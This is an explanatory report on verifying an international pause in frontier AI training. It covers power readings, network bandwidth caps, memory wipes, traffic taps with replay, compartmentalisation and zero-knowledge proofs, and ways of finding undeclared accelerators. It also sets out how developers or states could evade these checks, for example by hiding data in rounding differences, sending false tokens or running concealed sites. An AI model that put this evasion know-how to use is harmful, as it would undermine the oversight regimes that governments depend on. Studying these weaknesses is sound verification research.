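Power readings are weak evidence in a busy data centre because, as Kimpson and colleagues calculated, a developer can hide a lot of computing behind permitted work. A developer can't do this when the data centre is supposed to be off. A training run at the limit of 5 × 10^24 FLOP needs about 1,600 accelerators for 90 days. At 700 watts each, they would draw 1.1 megawatts before cooling, in a building that should need only enough power for lights and cameras. Inspectors could seal the main switches and read the meter without seeing any weights, code or customer data.

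The drawback is that all other computing stops too. The example developer would lose 216 million accelerator-hours in 90 days, worth about $430 million if it could have rented them out at $2 an hour. In the example disclosure by Dean and Larsen, 19 per cent of a company's computing serves customers, and the company trains on only 2 per cent of that work. Those customers would lose their service even though the aim is to stop training. David (in Somerville) expects a treaty would cost less, and so be more likely, if the tools for keeping data centres open were closer to ready.

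These tools are usually called inference-only verification. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines it as mechanisms meant to establish that monitored computing is used only for inference from permitted models. During a pause, the permitted models would be those whose weights the developer had committed to on day 0.

The best-known plan built around it is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group estimates that as little as 0.1 per cent of the world's computing might escape monitoring, which is the optimistic end of its 80 per cent confidence interval. If so, slowing training on monitored machines by much more than a factor of 1,000 would do little good, since the unmonitored ones would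 then be the bigger problem.

The model wording asks for less. If the measures slow training by a factor s, the example developer's listed accelerators can do at most

3.1 × 10^26 / s FLOP

of training in 90 days. A factor of 62 is enough to keep them below 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a factor of 1,000 would leave the developer with the equivalent of 100 unhindered accelerators.

### Limits on the network

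Training a large model usually takes many racks, which are cabinets holding perhaps 72 accelerators each. Each rack computes a gradient from its part of the batch, and the racks then average their gradients so that every copy of the model receives the same update. Racks that serve customers don't need to exchange gradients. They receive prompts and send answers, which take up very little space because they are text.

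Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much more bandwidth training needs than inference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Its gradient is 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so with a training step every ten seconds, each copy of the model has to send more than 100 gigabytes per second. An inference group of 72 GPUs, each processing 10,000 tokens per second, needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, which is roughly 100,000 times less.

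Racks in a data centre normally have two networks. The backend network carries gradients during training and some large intermediate results during inference, at very roughly 4 terabytes per second per rack. The frontend network carries prompts and answers, at perhaps 1 terabyte per second. *AI 2040*'s verification plan would physically remove the backend network. That alone would not slow training much, because the frontend network is nearly as fast, so the frontend network's bandwidth needs to be capped as well.

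If an update takes up N bytes and the cap is β bytes per second, a rack needs N/β seconds to send it. For a model with a trillion weights and one byte per weight, the cap has these effects:

| Cap per rack | Time to send one update | Updates in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None (about 1 TB/s) | 1 second | 7.8 million |
| 125 MB/s | 2.2 hours | 970 |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 78 |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 8 |

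A cap of 10 megabytes per second would slow a training run with ten-second steps by a factor of 10,000, so in 90 days it would make about 78 updates instead of the usual 780,000. Training methods that exchange less data make bandwidth limits less effective, although the one that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried was still easy to distinguish from inference.

The experiments used four A100 GPUs in two machines. Training two language models, one with 8 billion weights and one that uses only some of its weights for each token, produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second between the machines. Answering text queries produced around 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second with one request every two seconds. Generating video produced less traffic because each clip takes so long to compute.

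For text, a cap barely affects inference once the model is running. Loading the model is harder, because at 10 megabytes per second a two-terabyte model would take more than two days to reach a rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, which would confirm that they belong to a permitted model and then pass them on at full speed. Developers would also have to rewrite their serving software to keep large intermediate results within one rack.

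This measure reveals the least of all those that keep inference running, because the verifier sees only how much data passes and the developer can encrypt the contents. The test was far from realistic. It used four GPUs, which are few even for serving one large model, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable" because the developer's software took the measurements on the developer's hardware. A real limit would have to be built into equipment that the verifier could inspect, and it would have to cover every cable.

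#### What fits inside one rack

A cap on the traffic between racks does not prevent training within a rack. In 90 days, 72 of the example's accelerators can do 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, somewhat less than OpenAI's GPT-3 took in 2020. A model trained with that much compute would not be considered a frontier model today. But the model wording limits the total across all models, and 23 racks each training a separate small model would exceed that limit. Network limits therefore support a claim about the largest run on the listed accelerators much better than a claim about all the training done on them.

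Caps on network traffic are also weaker against reinforcement learning, because capped racks could still generate attempts at tasks for a small cluster elsewhere to train on. To hinder this, the verifier has to cap incoming traffic as well as outgoing, which slows the delivery of the updated weights that the racks need to generate the next attempts. A cap on incoming traffic causes problems for services that take in a lot of video.

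Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* adds two restrictions to the cap. The company would divide a data centre into pods, each with just enough memory to serve the largest permitted model. Training normally needs six to ten times as much fast memory as inference for a model of the same size, so training a model ten times larger than the permitted one would need about 60 times a pod's memory. A router would also assign incoming requests to pods at random, which would make it hard for one pod to send its results to another.

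These restrictions let Lucid Computing propose a looser cap of 1 gigabit per second for a pod of 72 GPUs (125 megabytes per second in the table). Lucid estimates that the cap would slow training by a factor of at least 350 for a model ten times larger than today's frontier models, but an AI model generated the analysis behind that figure. The design gives weaker guarantees for models of today's size or smaller, so it would hinder a developer less if they used a pause to pursue a better model rather than a bigger one.

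Developers would also have to change how they work. A pod could only answer requests, so software outside it would have to run a model's web searches and programs and send back the results as new requests. Lucid Computing expects modest re-engineering for ordinary text services and much more disruption for fine-tuning, interactive debugging and research code. It has not built the system or let anyone attack it. Rivals who distrust each other's equipment could each install their own limiter on the same cable, and the stricter of the two would always apply.

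### Wiping the memory

Training takes many steps, and each step needs the weights that the previous one produced. If a verifier regularly erased everything in a rack's memory and let the developer reload only permitted weights, a training run on that rack would have to start over after each erasure.

If the verifier orders the chips to erase themselves, the developer, who controls them, could still keep a copy of the data. Proofs of secure erasure address this problem. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed them in 2010 for small embedded devices, where malicious code might survive a software update. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, then asks for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it has no room for anything else.

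For a rack of AI chips, the verifier can ask for a random sample instead of everything. If the developer keeps back a fraction f of the memory, that fraction of the random data is missing, and the chance of answering n queries correctly is about

(1 − f)^n

A developer who held back 1 per cent of a rack's fast memory would pass a check of 460 queries about one time in 100. In a rack with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, that is 135 gigabytes. Detecting a tenth of that amount with the same reliability takes 4,600 queries. The rack has to be offline and answer within a strict time limit, or the developer could fetch the missing data from somewhere else.

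Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a first attempt to wipe the memory of a tray of Nvidia H200s. The company, which has also prototyped bandwidth limits, wanted a wipe that takes minutes and doesn't require the verifier to trust the developer's hardware. Its results imply that wiping a full rack would take about 24 hours and still leave roughly 110 terabytes unwiped, in spare areas of the solid-state drives that the computer cannot normally address. That is enough space for 55 copies of a trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight.

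If each wipe takes 24 hours, wiping every rack once a week would take up a seventh of the developer's capacity. The drives account for most of the delay and for the leftover space. Moving them out of the racks would solve the storage problem and might cut a wipe to about 43 minutes, so a daily wipe would take up 3 per cent of a rack's time. Verifiers might cut this to a few minutes by sending the random data over the fast backend network that the racks no longer need, but nobody has shown this.

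How often to wipe depends on the bandwidth cap. Between two wipes, a rack can send or receive at most β · T bytes, where T is the interval. At 10 megabytes per second, a day allows 864 gigabytes, most of a trillion-byte update, while an hour allows only 36 gigabytes, less than 4 per cent. With hourly wipes, a rack would lose nearly everything it had learned before it could pass it on. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests wiping every few minutes, which would erase new checkpoints before the developer could finish uploading them to its inference servers. If each wipe takes 43 minutes, however, wiping every few minutes is impossible, and wiping hourly would severely reduce the time available for inference.

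A wipe reveals none of the developer's secrets, because the verifier reads back only its own random data. But the verifier must control what the developer loads afterwards. If the developer could reload any file, it could save a half-trained model before the wipe and then resume training it.

### Recording the traffic and replaying samples

Bandwidth caps and wipes make training inefficient but don't show what the machines did. Taps on the network cables can provide that evidence. A tap copies or hashes all traffic into and out of a rack. The verifier later picks some of it at random and has another machine repeat the computation. If running the recorded prompt through a permitted model gives the recorded answer, the traffic is genuine inference.

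Cankaya and colleagues' device hashes traffic in this way at the boundary of a data centre. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes the rest of the system that would be needed. The developer stores the original data and, when the verifier challenges a record, loads that data into a sealed evaluation facility. The verifier relies on the facility to report accurately, and the developer relies on it to reveal nothing beyond an agreed report. Several different machines repeat each computation and compare results, so the two sides don't need a single processor that they both trust. They both need to trust only simple analogue parts that anyone can inspect. According to the overview, the records could identify every forward pass, the hardware that ran it and when it ran.

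Taps on the rack's cables give the verifier a complete record of what leaves the rack, because the cables are finite in number and everything that leaves has to pass through them. A proof-of-learning lacks this completeness. With the taps in place, each replay only has to confirm the positive claim that a permitted program produced a particular output.

The verifier needs to replay only a small fraction of the tasks. Suppose the replay machines have 1 per cent of the data centre's computing capacity and are ten times less efficient, because they run the developer's programs on unfamiliar chips. They can check one task in 1,000. A developer who submitted 3,000 false tasks would then have about a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection. If each task is no larger than reading a million tokens with a trillion-weight model, or 2 × 10^18 FLOP, the 3,000 tasks total at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which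 is less than a hundredth of the limit in the model wording.

This covers only work whose results leave the rack. A developer could still train a new model inside the rack but could not get it out, because sending it would produce traffic that no permitted program could reproduce. Combining taps with wipes would also destroy the model. To support a limit on the total amount of training, the verifier would still have to consider how much spare computing capacity the racks had, which brings back the problem of the unaccounted share.

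#### Exact replay

Small rounding differences could let a developer explain away a mismatch or hide messages in its outputs. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets a demanding target of keeping hidden messages below 0.01 per cent of the traffic, so that developers could not smuggle out attempts at tasks for use in reinforcement learning.

Software that always does its arithmetic in the same order removes the differences, and the slowdown seems tolerable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its version, and the American company Thinking Machines reports 5 per cent. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a method that avoids the slowdown. The method leaves the ordinary software unchanged and has the developer report extra information about how each computation ran, which lets the verifier reproduce the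 output bit for bit, so a check either passes or fails.

#### Whose hardware does the replay

A replay machine that both sides trust would be very hard to build, so one side will probably have to rely on the other's.

If the verifier supplies the machine, it knows exactly which program runs and can compare it with a list of permitted programs and weights. The list avoids the need for a perfect test of arbitrary code, which Rice's theorem rules out. The developer worries that the machine could leak the developer's secrets. Physical isolation might hold covert leaks to a few kilobits per second for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. At one kilobit per second, stealing a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight would take about 250 years. But a ten-kilobyte file describing a new training method would take only 80 seconds, and the same channel could carry about ten megabytes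 of customers' messages a day.

If the developer supplies the machine, the developer can keep its secrets private. The verifier sees only hashes of the inputs and outputs and can confirm that they match the traffic on the cables. But the verifier can't read the program, and a secret training program also turns inputs into outputs, so matching hashes don't rule out training. To rule it out, the verifier would need some property that it could check from outside the machine and that training couldn't have.

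### Small, separate tasks

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose such a property. They call a data centre's work compartmentalised if its traffic divides into pairs of an input x(i) and an output y(i), such that for every pair

size of x(i) ≤ a, size of y(i) ≤ b, FLOP needed to get y(i) from x(i) ≤ c

where a, b and c are limits that the two sides agree in advance. The program and the model's weights are also fixed in advance by a commitment, and every task starts from them afresh.

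Inference meets these conditions. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about two megabytes, and the answer depends only on the prompt and the committed model. Training a trillion-weight model on a trillion tokens takes a million times as much input and about three million times as much computing (6 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 2 × 10^18 for the same model to process the prompt). Run as a single task, this training would exceed the limits on input and computing by a factor of a million or more.

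A developer might divide the training into tasks small enough to pass. Each task would need the results of the previous one as input, because nothing carries over between tasks. For the largest open models, the weights and other training state total between 10 and 20 terabytes, up to ten million times the size of the prompt. Compression would narrow that gap, but it would have to shrink the data by several orders of magnitude to fit.

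Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even with training algorithms designed to defeat the checks. The argument doesn't depend on recognising training code, so it extends to methods not yet invented. The checks also let the developer keep its weights, code and customer data private. The burden on inference is exact replay and the machines needed to do it.

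The property can't show which model is running. Attempts at reinforcement learning tasks have small inputs and outputs, like customers' requests. A developer could run such attempts all day in perfectly compartmentalised form and train on them elsewhere. This would breach the model wording, which counts producing training data as training. Tight bandwidth limits and regular wipes would help, because the developer would have to keep bringing in updated weights.

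### Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled answers

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier could confirm that a permitted model produced an answer, without the weights going onto anyone else's hardware. Anthropic developed its system, FlashProve, partly for customers, who currently can't tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model. For a pause, the developer would commit to its permitted models, the taps would record all the traffic, and the verifier would demand proofs for a random sample of tokens.

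The proofs need far too much computing to cover every token, which is the usual objection to them. On very small models, proving one token in the arithmetic that chips actually use takes more than a million times as long as producing it. Proving only a random sample of tokens makes this less of an obstacle. If a proof takes r times as much computing as producing the token, and the developer reserves a share s of its capacity for proofs, it can prove a fraction s/r of its tokens. A cheating developer could expect to send about r/s false tokens before a challenge caught one.

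With r at a million and s at 0.1 per cent, that is a billion false tokens. At two bytes each, they could carry two gigabytes of smuggled data, a thousandth of a two-terabyte model. If the racks also exchange each token's intermediate results, at perhaps 30 kilobytes per token, a billion false tokens could carry 30 terabytes, enough for 15 such models. Lowering r to 95, the upper end of the overhead range reported for FlashProve, would reduce the expected number of false tokens to 95,000 and the smuggled data to less than three gigabytes, even with intermediate results included.

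The overhead depends on what the developer has to prove. Each token depends on all the text before it, so a simple design proves the whole text again for each new token, which multiplies the work by about 10,000 for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. If the developer publishes hashes of its intermediate results along the way, it should be able to prove a single step from them. Replacing the chips' arithmetic with whole numbers makes proofs about ten times faster on small models, but the answers then differ slightly from the chips' original output, which leaves room to hide about 0.3 bits in each token. Since a token carries only a few bits, roughly a tenth of the channel could carry hidden data.

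Software faults are another risk. Programs that generate these proofs have repeatedly omitted a necessary condition, and anyone who finds the omission can prove a false claim undetected. Existing systems also tend to hide a model's weights but not its architecture, which some developers also consider secret.

### What to build first

*AI 2040* proposes focusing on inference-only verification first and verified training later. Verifying training means checking that any training that takes place follows agreed rules, such as a limit on FLOP. Lui considers this arguably the harder technical problem. An inference service runs a few fixed programs millions of times, while researchers constantly write new training code. The design in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* is about three years from a deployable proof of concept, even for ordinary pretraining, and a pause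 might have to begin sooner.

Imperfect measures could also give governments time to develop better ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that either frequent wipes or strict replay would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that finding a way around them would take at least a year, if it is possible at all. Putting the measures in place might take another year, giving governments two years in total. The estimate assumes that AI doesn't rapidly speed up the search for new algorithms. This is a strong assumption, because developers could still use their best models for research during the pause.

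On 1 December 2026, Lui warned against committing all or most technical and political effort to inference-only verification, as interest among researchers who work on verifying computing shifts towards it. She objects to relying on a single approach, but she doesn't consider inference-only verification useless, want work on it to stop, or call for a rushed switch to training verification.

Inference-only verification fits a complete pause, which no developer has yet promised. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of one model but continued the rest of its research, so its machines would fail an inference-only check even though the company had kept its commitment. A developer would need a different kind of evidence to show that it was keeping to a partial pause.

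The line between inference and training may also become less useful. Ansari points out that models can now gain ability by using more compute during inference, and that methods for adapting finished models are becoming more powerful. A rule against training would not restrict the extra inference compute. If training and inference also come to look more alike to a monitor, the rule would become harder to enforce. Ansari finds no comprehensive framework in the literature for governing inference compute.

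Another criticism concerns what happens if an agreement collapses. In *Plan A*, a list of open questions published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) cites Tom Davidson's objection that the plan accumulates "dry tinder", meaning large amounts of computing that only rules keep away from AI research. Without the restrictions, the example developer's 100,000 accelerators could do 10^25 FLOP of training in three days. Physically removing the backend network would add to that time because someone would have to reinstall it, while a software cap could disappear in minutes. Larsen is interested in a version of the plan that limits the amount of computing instead, which he thinks would also be easier to enforce.

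By November, members of the AI Futures Project were instead recommending Lifland's proposal for verified compute disclosures as a first step. Disclosures work with a partial pause, and companies could start making them without rebuilding their networks.

The two approaches could cover different parts of the same company. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowed-down company, 51 per cent of the computing serves customers and 11 per cent runs classifiers that guard against misuse. Both are inference, so 62,000 of the example developer's 100,000 accelerators could operate behind bandwidth caps and taps, and auditors would have to account in detail for only the other 38,000. If their accounting were accurate to within 6 per cent, the largest training run they could miss would be about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 1.9 × 10^25 if they audited the whole company with the same percentage error.

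## Finding hardware that was never declared

These figures apply only to accelerators the developer has listed. Inspectors pick chips from a registry, auditors subtract verified work from the capacity of known machines, and a bandwidth cap works only on a cable someone has found. A developer that keeps 1,600 accelerators off the list can reach the limit in the model wording within 90 days without any of these checks detecting it.

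A cheating developer will take the route with the lowest risk of detection, so a set of checks is only as strong as its weakest part, as Baker and colleagues point out. If the checks on listed accelerators would catch 95 per cent of violations and the search for unlisted accelerators would catch half, the developer will train on unlisted ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and divided enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations on monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. The proposals give this search less attention than monitoring known chips.

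### Production and sales records

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Inspectors at these companies could start tracking chips from factory to owner, as Shavit proposed. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today and expect it to remain so for some years. If the tracking works, verifiers need to search only for chips sold before it began.

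Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* presents a public estimate of who owns the world's AI chips, based on company accounts, capital spending and analysts' figures. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the total at 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

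Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips, although it looked only for large sites.

Sales records also become less reliable once chips change hands. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting suggesting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power smugglers have brought into China in two ways, using evidence of chips being diverted from their legitimate routes and evidence of chips being resold. Each smuggled chip must be both diverted and resold, so a large difference between the two estimates would suggest that one is incomplete.

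Location checks could reveal such diversions sooner. A server sends a challenge to a chip, which signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the exchange. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's key could reply from somewhere else. A chip that has been switched off or disconnected doesn't answer, so the verifier learns that it is missing but not where it went.

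### Heat and electricity

Satellite images can reveal large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by showing their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a cooling tower on a small building is unusual.

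A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, few enough for a verifier to examine individually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much. A state could also avoid these records by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft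 carriers could supply.

The ratings below, by Koopmanschap and Barten, assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. The second row shows how much training each site could do at the speed used for the example developer.

| | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FLOP in 90 days** | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| **Satellites** | Work | Work | Fail | Fail |
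| **Aircraft and drones** | Work | Work | Work partly | Fail |
| **Electricity records** | Work | Work partly | Work partly | Fail |
| **Documents and human sources** | Work | Work | Work partly | Work partly |

Satellites, aircraft and electricity records are only partly effective at finding a concealed site of 100,000 H100s, and they fail to find one of 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they say the evidence on concealment is thin. A site of 10,000 could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Even without concealment, satellites would be unlikely to find two sites of 1,000 H100s each, which together could put a developer over the limit for unlisted hardware.

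These thresholds will get worse for the verifier. Scher and Thiergart report that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the year before. If that continues for three years, a 10-megawatt site will hold the equivalent of about 41,000 H100s and will need only a week to perform 10^25 FLOP.

Public searches already miss sites larger than this. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centres below 100 megawatts may go unreported and could together hold significant computing power. States might also build in unusual locations. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train frontier models under the sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal the site.

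### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People can reveal a site that has no distinctive cooling or power use, because somebody has to buy the chips, install them and run the training. If 50 people know about a hidden run and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. With ten people it is 18 per cent. Small sites are therefore harder to find through informants as well as by satellite, and an organiser who recruits only loyal staff lowers the chance further.

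Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, with plenty of precedents, but are unsure how well they would work against a determined state. Interviews have a similar weakness because people may lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies can recruit spies and intercept communications without the other side's consent, but outsiders will find the agencies' claims harder to check, and an agency may refuse to reveal how it knows what it claims.

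AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It compares hiding a training run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air traffic control noticing. The comparison suits laboratories and data centres that inspectors can enter, but they can't question anyone at a site they don't know about. Interviews elsewhere could still provide leads, for example if several engineers had left a known laboratory for an employer that nobody can identify.

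### Why several sources are worth more than one

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips;
- taps on the network between chips;
- analogue sensors, such as power meters;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

They treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements. Once fully developed, each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own, including by finding hidden data centres. The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, while the technical ones need substantial research before they would be hard to circumvent.

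If the sources are independent, the chance that at least one detects a hidden site is

1 − (1 − d(1)) × (1 − d(2)) × … × (1 − d(n))

where d(i) is the chance that source i detects it. Suppose sales records have a 50 per cent chance, intelligence 40, whistleblowers 30 and interviews 20. None of these is impressive, but together they have an 83 per cent chance. If they all found nothing, a verifier who began with a 20 per cent probability of hidden training would lower it to about 4 per cent.

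These figures are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that the sources are independent. Satellites and aircraft are both used to look for cooling equipment, so a developer that conceals it may defeat both. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if the staff are loyal. If there were a 10 per cent chance that a state had found a way to defeat all four sources at once, the combined chance of detection would fall from 83 to 75 per cent, and adding more sources with the same weakness could not raise it above 90 per cent. A verifier with three sources that depend on staff would gain more from chip sales records than from a fourth source that depends on staff.

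Combining independent sources also reduces false leads. Electricity records might identify hundreds of buildings with a steady load of 10 megawatts, most of them legitimate. A verifier who also knew which companies near those buildings had bought accelerators would have far fewer to visit.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with undeclared activity for decades, and Baker and colleagues adapted their own framework from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the agency's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors check that none has gone missing. The agency's safeguards glossary gives the scale of this task in "significant quantities", the amounts at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

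Iraq had such an agreement. Inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre and accounted for the material Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, a Security Council resolution gave them much wider access, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. The earlier inspections had correctly found that the declared material was in place, but they were not designed to check whether Iraq had declared everything.

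The agency's board later confirmed that safeguards should verify the completeness of a state's declarations as well as their correctness. In 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540. A state that adopts it must also declare uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and exports of specified equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. The extra declarations let inspectors look for contradictions, such as a factory that makes centrifuge parts in a country with no declared enrichment plant.

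In its annual safeguards statements, the agency concludes for some states with an Additional Protocol that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It bases this conclusion on finding no indication that declared material was diverted and no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities. For states without a protocol, or whose evaluation is unfinished, it normally draws a conclusion only about declared material.

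The agency reports "no indication" as the result of a search, without attaching a probability to it. A verifier of a training pause could use similar wording, but rivals would also need the estimate that the model wording requires, because a search that reliably finds sites with 100,000 accelerators may easily miss one with 1,000.

#### Where the comparison fails

Handling uranium or plutonium leaves traces. In 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency's analysis of samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Training leaves no comparable residue on a chip. A chip that spent February training a secret model looks the same in April as one that spent February running models for customers, unless something recorded its work at the time.

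The computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while a significant quantity of plutonium stays at 8 kilograms. A state can also copy a finished model onto a few drives, which it can't do with plutonium, and then dismantle the site that trained it. Because a training run can take only days, inspectors who arrive a month late may find nothing.

Legitimate use of AI chips is also far more widespread than that of uranium. Commercial data centres hold millions of these chips, and nearly all of them do ordinary work. But advanced chips come from a few factories and can carry serial numbers and cryptographic keys, whereas many countries have uranium in the ground. New chips may therefore be easier to track than new uranium, even if existing chips are harder to find.

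### How much could stay hidden

The 0.1 per cent figure from *AI 2040* is the low end of a range. The full estimate, quoted in a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, is that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, started a year before an agreement, could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80 per cent confidence interval assumes that the US also acts competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is more than 1.4 per cent of today's stock because the scenario's agreement comes later, when there are many more chips. A reply adds that the median does not allow for the chance of finding the project afterwards.

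To apply the range to the present, a verifier needs an estimate of today's stock. The count of 20.2 million chips is somewhat out of date. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the whole stock grew at that rate for a year after the count, it would now be equivalent to about 50 million H100s, treating each counted chip as one H100. The time needed for a run of F FLOP is then

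t = F / (h · S · r)

where h is the hidden share, S the world's stock and r the speed of one accelerator, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the running example.

| Hidden hardware | Accelerators | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of 20 million | 20,000 | 14 days | 145 days |
| 0.1% of 50 million | 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days |
| 1.4% of 20 million | 280,000 | 1 day | 10 days |
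| 1.4% of 50 million | 700,000 | 10 hours | 4 days |
| Median in *AI 2040* | 1.5 million | 5 hours | 2 days |

The calculation assumes that the accelerators work together efficiently. Spreading them over many small sites would make them harder to find but would usually slow the training.

Even the smaller, optimistic estimate of hidden hardware would be enough to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP well within a 90-day pause. Only the larger estimate would be enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. To keep hidden training under the model wording's limit of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would have to reduce the hidden share to about 0.008 per cent of 20 million chips, less than a tenth of the optimistic figure.

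The supporters of the plan in *AI 2040* can tolerate much more hidden hardware because they ask whether a hidden project could gain a decisive lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the scenario's forecasters expect to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They calculate that a project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. With 1.5 per cent of today's smaller stock, the same project could do 10^25 FLOP of training in about a day. Both figures can be right, since a single run may break a pause without giving its owner a decisive lead. The plan also lets monitored AI development continue, so the hidden project has to catch up with rivals that are still advancing, which it would not have to do in a complete pause.

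### One company or two states

When only one company has paused, its most likely source of undeclared hardware is a cloud contract. At $2 an hour, enough accelerator time for 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, and the company needs no building or power supply of its own. It could rent the machines through a subsidiary, a contractor or a friendly investor. Satellites are little help, because the data centre is already known and its owner may not know what the customer is running.

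A developer that rents computing leaves records with the provider. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing. A verifier could cover most of the market by obtaining these companies' billing records for the developer and its affiliates. A letter from the provider would be weaker evidence than billing records, especially if the provider had invested in the developer. The remaining 30 per cent of a stock of 20 million accelerators is still six million, spread across many more owners. But if the developer's own government supports the pause, it can demand documents and protect employees who come forward.

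When states agree to a pause, a government may itself hide hardware. It could close its airspace, punish informants, and order cloud providers and electricity companies to keep quiet. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected state from those that need its approval or special rules about hardware. A state that intends to cheat can obstruct the methods that need its approval, leaving its rival more dependent on satellites, intelligence and sales records from abroad.

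Those sales records have to be compared with a national total, which is uncertain. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the size of China's stock an unanswered question and tries to estimate it in two ways, by counting the chips China could have obtained and by working out how many its AI models would need. If China had 2 million accelerators and the estimate were off by a tenth, the error would be 200,000 accelerators, enough to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a day and a half.

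States may also have different reasons to cheat. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the forecasters' estimate that a covert project in their scenario has less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. The forecasters conclude that it would not be worth attempting, but the reader replies that China could benefit even if its project failed, because the agreement would still have slowed the United States.
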